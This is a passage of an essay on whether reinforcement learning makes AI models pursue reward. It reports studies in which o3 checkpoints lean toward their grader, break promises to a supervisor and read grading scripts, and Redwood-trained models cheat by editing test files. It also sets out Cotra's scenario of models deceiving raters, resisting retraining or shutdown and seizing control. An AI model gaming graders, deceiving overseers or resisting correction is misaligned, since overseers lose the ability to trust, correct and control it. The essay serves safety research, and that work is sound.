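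Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and has specified what would prove him wrong:

- Given a clear choice, a system trained by reinforcement learning takes reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse contexts.
- The behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so.
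- The system tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

A second prediction adds the condition that the behaviour must not come from imitating what people write about AI. Researchers could show this by replicating the result in a model whose training text never mentioned AI. The third condition on the list requires more than the pizza test, which covers only what the system chooses. A model that reliably preferred reward to the task but never interfered with the signal would not refute Turner's prediction.

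### Measuring reward-seeking

A model's written reasoning can't show what the model is seeking because, as Turner notes, "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be a loose way of talking about doing well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research instead measured how a model's behaviour changed when they changed its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

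The researchers had a language model write thousands of fake memos, articles and manuals. In one set of about 4,600 documents, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that uses comprehensions, which build lists in a single expression. In another set, users prefer the longer for-loop. The researchers trained one copy of the model on both sets and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same tasks. For example, if the first copy used comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. They left the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve them or suspect a test.

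The two authorities' preferences have to conflict, because a model that learns what one authority prefers may assume the other agrees. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must favour them too, and used them. To check the finished method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had been trained to please, but on three of four evaluations the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers thought they had trained that version too weakly.

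They then tested four saved stages, or checkpoints, of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before it had any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning, while results on conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The gap clearly grew on simple Python tasks, but results were mixed on more realistic programming exercises.

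The researchers also tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the job. They used documents to make the model believe either that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second, compared with 40% and 24% for an early checkpoint. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the first belief did not make it more dishonest, but the second made it much more honest.

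Redwood Research had separately trained two models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one set of short tasks, this training raised the average gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than how to edit test files.

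### What the measurements mean for Turner's claims

These results fit Turner's claim that reward is not automatically, by definition, the target. Højmark and colleagues cite him when they say that a model can score well without representing reward at all, and they found that the tendency differs between models and between stages of training. The results don't affect his claim that reward functions don't represent goals. They count against his prediction that trained systems won't primarily optimize the reward signal, because the tendency to follow the grader grew during ordinary training. But this was a single training run of one model family, tested mostly on short tasks.

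"Reward-seeking" in this study is also broader than what Turner denied. His claim was about systems that value reward for itself, while the study's term covers any model that acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. Graders here include those that only evaluate a finished model and monitors that watch it in use. A model might follow the grader because it values approval for its own sake or because it wants to avoid being changed, and the measurement does not separate these motives.

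The study does not meet Turner's criteria. A program written in the grader's preferred style still works, and the model that breaks its promise does so to complete the task, so neither case required a model to give up the task for reward. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts, well below Turner's 70%. Some checkpoints searched for the grading script and read it, but reading the script doesn't alter the reward.

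One case comes close to the pizza test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. The model gave up the task for the reward, but it did not alter the reward signal, and the researchers picked this transcript as an illustration. Redwood's models, by contrast, changed the files that decided their reward. Whether that counts as tampering depends, as with the timer, on whether the tests are part of the reward mechanism or only an input to it.

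## Whether the case for AI risk depends on the words

In the comments under *Dreams of AI alignment*, Greenblatt wrote that most of the relevant people already agree the terms are suggestive and that this is bad. Turner doubted this because he thought some of those people had invented the terms and still used them. But they disagreed mainly about the case for accident risk, so Greenblatt asked whether one argument for it amounted to word games. Turner answered that "a substantial portion of it" did.

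Greenblatt thought many arguments for AI risk were poor, but he blamed sloppy reasoning and bad predictions more than vocabulary. The argument he defended comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research.

### Cotra's scenario

Cotra argues that AI systems will more likely than not take over if three assumptions hold. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can. The second is that reinforcement learning from human ratings and other scores, applied to larger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce a model that can do scientific research by itself. The third is that companies make sure their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra is asking what would happen if companies were this reckless, not claiming that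 they will be.

In her story, a company trains one model in a laboratory and then releases many copies of it:

1. The company rewards the model for doing well on a wide range of tasks and for behaving in ways that human raters consider safe.
2. The model becomes good at making creative, long-term plans, even in unfamiliar situations.
3. It comes to understand that it is an AI in training, where its scores come from and what its raters believe.
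4. Because raters make mistakes, deception sometimes earns more reward than honesty. The model learns to "play the training game": it looks as good as possible to the raters, and knowingly goes against their intentions whenever that raises its reward.
5. The company puts a huge number of copies to work on research. They change the world faster than people can follow, until seizing control serves them better than continuing to please the raters.

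To illustrate the training game, Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training the model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the earth goes round the sun, it would get more reward for hiding this than for announcing it. Today's raters presumably have false beliefs too. The company could hire more thoughtful raters, but the model would then get more reward for whatever fooled them. If the company caught and punished a failed attempt to seize control, the model might only learn to wait for a better chance.

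### The argument without the word "reward"

Turner thinks Cotra relies heavily on the word "reward" when she predicts how the model will behave after release. Without the word, he wrote, it is "harder to justify privileging specific hypotheses" about the model's long-term goals. He had made this complaint before in a short post, and Greenblatt found the replies from Cotra and Paul Christiano reasonable. Greenblatt suggested replacing "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement", and thought Cotra's argument would "stand totally fine".

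The first three steps of the case don't depend on whether anyone calls the score "reward". They describe how the company trains the model and what the model becomes able to do. Whether this kind of training produces a skilled planner that understands its own situation is a question about capability.

The training game is more complicated. Whatever words we use, lies will sometimes get stronger reinforcement than the truth, because raters sometimes believe false things. But Cotra's argument also requires the model to understand this and act on it. She writes that the model is "incentivized" to play the training game, and "incentivized" is on Turner's list of phrases. In a footnote, she defines the word to mean only that this behaviour would earn more reward than the alternatives, and she treats whether training would find the behaviour as a separate question. She is less careful in her summary,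 where she writes that training the model "pushes it to maximize its expected reward", and that this will push it to use what it understands and deceive people.

In neutral terms, training strengthens whatever computation produced the highly rated answers. In the Church's model, that might be a calculation about what the priests want to hear, or just a habit of repeating what priests say about astronomy. Since either would produce the approved answer, Cotra also has to assume that calculating scores higher than habit across many tasks and that training will produce it. She argues that it would be odd for training to be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist but too weak to move it away from honesty when honesty consistently scores worse. In the essay's *Appendices* she adds that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way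 that training falls short of the optimum. She would feel better if researchers could correctly predict such shortfalls many times in advance.

That is a good answer to someone who is confident that the model will be honest. It is less convincing to someone who is merely unsure, because training often stops short of the best-scoring policy, and a person can doubt that training will reach it in this case without being able to explain why. There is now some direct evidence for Cotra's premise, since OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to follow its grader during reinforcement learning.

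The word "reward" matters most in the last step. Cotra first supposes that the released copies go on maximizing reward. She calls this a natural generalization, and considers a takeover a sign that the model has generalized well, because it would be doing "the same task (reward-maximization) in a new domain". But if we replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement", we have to ask what the thing was. When a model fixes a bug and gets a high score, it could be the working program, the rater's satisfaction or the number in the company's records. A model that had learned to pursue working programs would also be generalizing well if it kept writing them after release.

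Cotra does discuss what "maximize reward" might mean. A model whose goal was a high recorded number could seize the data centre and edit the number. One whose goal was for people to enter a high number could take them hostage, and one whose goal was people's good opinion could show them false reports. Greenblatt thinks the recorded number is a very unlikely goal, but he finds the passage careful overall. Still, all these goals concern the scoring process, and Turner is right that the word "reward" makes it easy to overlook another possible goal, the working program.

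We can defend the prediction without saying what the model thinks about. If training has selected a policy that finds creative ways to score well in many different situations, we can reasonably guess that it will score well in the next one too. But this guess is least reliable in a situation very unlike training, such as one where the model could overpower its raters.

Cotra then drops the assumption that the model wants reward. She supposes instead that training gave the copies their motives in some tangled way, as evolution gave humans desires for companionship and prestige, and she compares the copies to an advanced alien species. Whatever the copies want, she argues, they would probably get more of it if people could not shut them down or retrain them. The substitution does not affect this part of the argument, and Turner's reasoning gives it some support. His trash-collecting AI leaves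 the reward button alone because pressing it would change what the AI cares about, and an AI that reasons this way also has a motive to stop people from retraining it.

Cotra doesn't expect kind motives to save the company. A model that wanted to help people would still have scored best by playing the training game, so in the laboratory it would have acted just like a model that wanted something else. But this part of the argument assumes that the copies have motives that power over the world would serve. A model that only wants to finish its current task, or that has many habits and no larger plans, would gain little from a coup. Without the word "reward", the argument depends mostly on what we mean by "goal".

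Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection. In *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, Cotra points out that her essay consistently discusses both a model that cares about reward and one that cares about something else. Ngo agreed, but objected that she mainly works out the reward case and then says the same dynamics apply to others. He argued that predictions about new situations depend on the model's motives. Cotra called reward-seeking both plausible and the best case, so she thought it useful to show that even this case ends badly. Ngo strongly disagreed that it was the best case: "policies could just learn human values!" He also found it harder to imagine what pursuing reward on a large scale would mean than what pursuing a goal such as making money would mean.

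Another commenter there, cfoster0, pointed out that reward usually comes after the decision it scores, whereas a gold coin or a finish line is visible beforehand. Training might therefore teach a model to base its decisions on coins and finish lines before it learns to predict reward. This argument is less convincing for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

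Some later writing still starts from Cotra's scenario. For example, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* discusses AIs that are partly motivated by reward, and calls the way the AI takes over in her essay a ratchet.

### "Goal-directed optimizers"

A footnote in Turner's post pokes fun at people who say they are worried about goal-directed optimizers, aren't sure what these are, and so plan to work on becoming less confused. One commenter replied that it makes sense to be both worried and confused, because the theory behind the concept has threatening implications and unsolved problems. The commenter added that the community had inherited the concept from academic work such as decision theory, which economists have relied on for decades. Turner answered that people could also decide that the theory may not be the best way to think about trained networks, and keep it in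 mind while they work on something else.

Turner then suggested that the two of them were talking past each other. He believes that people will eventually have AIs that act autonomously to achieve certain tasks, which he calls a weak claim that is easy to defend. But he does not believe that real AIs will have the "specific kinds of internal consequentialist structure" that classic alignment theory describes, out of the many kinds they could have. He says the argument depends on the claim that AIs will have this structure, and so be goal-directed optimizers, but that this claim is hard to defend.

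The commenter gave several reasons to expect goal-directed optimizers. Humans are partly such optimizers, and many will want something faster and more reliable than a brain to pursue their goals for them. Competition may push them to do this before they are ready. Developers who don't worry about safety may build an optimizer because it is the easiest kind of general AI to stumble on or because they are copying how humans think. A large organisation of people and AIs may also behave like an optimizer even if none of the AIs in it does.

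Most of these are reasons to expect autonomous AIs that get things done, which Turner accepts. Someone who hands a business over to an AI wants it to make money, and may not care how the AI works inside.

The commenter's other reasons do concern the structure. Coherence arguments start from the fact that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose by its own standards. Suppose it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. If it starts with tea, it can pay for juice, then coffee, then tea again, and end up three pennies poorer with the same drink. A capable system might therefore move towards preferences that a single utility function can describe. The commenter gave this argument some weight, but thought that reflective stability alone justified studying such systems. A system is reflectively stable if it can examine its motives and would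 choose to keep them. The commenter knew of no other kind of motivation that looks anywhere close to meeting that condition.

Turner answered with his example of a system that cares about dogs and diamonds and works out a utility function to suit itself. The commenter asked what would happen if the system chose badly, if its choice suited the AI but not people, or if competition forced it to become an optimizer before it was ready. These questions should worry anyone who finds Turner's picture reassuring. But they don't show that AIs will resemble the single-minded maximizers of the older theory, which is the claim Turner rejected.

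Another commenter compared the theorists to someone who points at a spot on a blank map and confidently declares that a dragon lives there. This person has never seen a dragon and doesn't know exactly what one is, but plans to clear this up by thinking very hard and classifying the probable subspecies. When challenged, they reply that humans have some dragon-like features, and that dragons are so powerful that other creatures will tend to become dragons.

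Greenblatt replied that this couldn't mean that future AIs won't pursue goals, because AI agents obviously already do, "perhaps rather stupidly". Their goals are instructions in ordinary language. He was using "goal" in its usual sense, just as people call something a chair if it has the right shape and they sit on it. He wondered whether the commenter meant something narrower, for example that AIs will never consistently pursue specific goals that nobody trained or instructed them to pursue.

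AI agents now carry out long software tasks with little supervision. This settles Turner's weak claim and makes the planning ability in Cotra's scenario much less hypothetical than it was in 2022, but it doesn't settle the claim that the case for AI risk depends on. An agent that works on one instruction for a day has to plan, notice its mistakes and stick to its goal, but that goal may come entirely from the instruction and last only as long as the job. Better evidence would be an agent that pursued the same goal across many unrelated jobs, including jobs where its instructions gave it no reason to.

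### Careless arguments and careful people

Many people may believe in AI risk because of word games, even if the best arguments for it don't consist of them. One commenter had met a lot of people whose confident predictions of doom rested on word games, and suspected that recruitment was partly to blame. Very junior people recruit even more junior people, often through student groups. With little time to explain, they compress long philosophical arguments about particular disasters into analogies and suggestive words. The commenter thought that more general arguments hold up better, such as Greenblatt's argument that AI might be a really big deal, so accidents are at least worth thinking about. That argument can be made with hardly any of the terms Turner lists, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

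Another commenter agreed that only a handful of people understand the arguments well enough to avoid being misled by names, but felt a strong urge to push back on posts like Turner's. The commenter argued that if a critic points out enough people making these mistakes, readers will also discount the people who don't make them. They also said that common mistakes don't show the field has failed, because a field's success depends much more on its best work than its average work. This last point seems right about the case for AI risk, since a sound argument stays sound however many people garble it. It is less useful to the newcomers Turner worried about, who have to decide whom to trust before they can tell which work is best.

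### Bostrom, and the opposite mistake

Another commenter asked Turner for concrete examples of a substantial part of the case for risk that rested on word games. In March 2024, the month after the original post, Turner published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where "x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction. One of its targets is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to Turner, Bostrom wrongly assumed that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximize reward, and then dismissed it as a way to make useful, aligned AI. But by 2024 developers were using reinforcement learning from human ratings to make models such as GPT-4 behave well, and Turner counted it among the best alignment tools available. He said he wasn't arguing for optimism about future systems.

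This supports the claim about risk better than the dispute over Cotra does, because it identifies a conclusion in a central book that seems to depend on the misreading. Several commenters thought Turner was unfair. One replied that the algorithms Bostrom specified were not the simple policy gradient methods Turner had in mind. Another pointed out that training on human ratings is very different from the older setting, in which a system acts by itself and the state of the world determines its reward. If they are right, Bostrom's mistake was partly about which systems people would build.

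In a longer reply, one commenter disputed that people had gone wrong because they didn't know how the training worked. The commenter had heard people explain policy gradients since 2016 as making high-reward attempts more likely, and had taught them that way. In the commenter's view, people confused a policy that training has optimized for reward with one that is optimal for reward, for several reasons. Some wanted to understand ideal agents before real ones. Others expected the best possible policy to be a better guide to powerful future AI than the weak systems of the day. The most impressive systems of the mid-2010s also contained a part that searched for actions with high estimated reward. The commenter agreed that phrases such as "optimized for" and "optimal for" are easy to mix up, but thought this was only one cause. If that history is accurate, better names would have prevented only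 some of the errors.

Turner answered that people can know the formula without thinking in terms of it, like an economist with a doctorate who buys a lottery ticket every week, and gave Bengio as an example. Another participant asked how "Alice is confused" differs from "Alice disagrees with me", and objected that the first wording pressures onlookers to assume Alice is wrong.

The commenter who wrote the longer reply also warned that mechanical descriptions can mislead people in the opposite direction. Someone who learns that reinforcement learning just makes some attempts more probable may conclude that it can never produce an intelligent system that pursues a goal. According to the commenter, many academics in machine learning made this mistake. Others reasoned in the same way that a model trained to predict the next word could only be a statistical parrot, and recent progress has shown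 how bad that inference was. Both groups mistook an accurate description of the training procedure for a description of the trained system, which is also how "reward" misleads people. Nobody can tell from Turner's phrase "per-datapoint learning rate modifier" what a network will be able to do after many thousands of updates.
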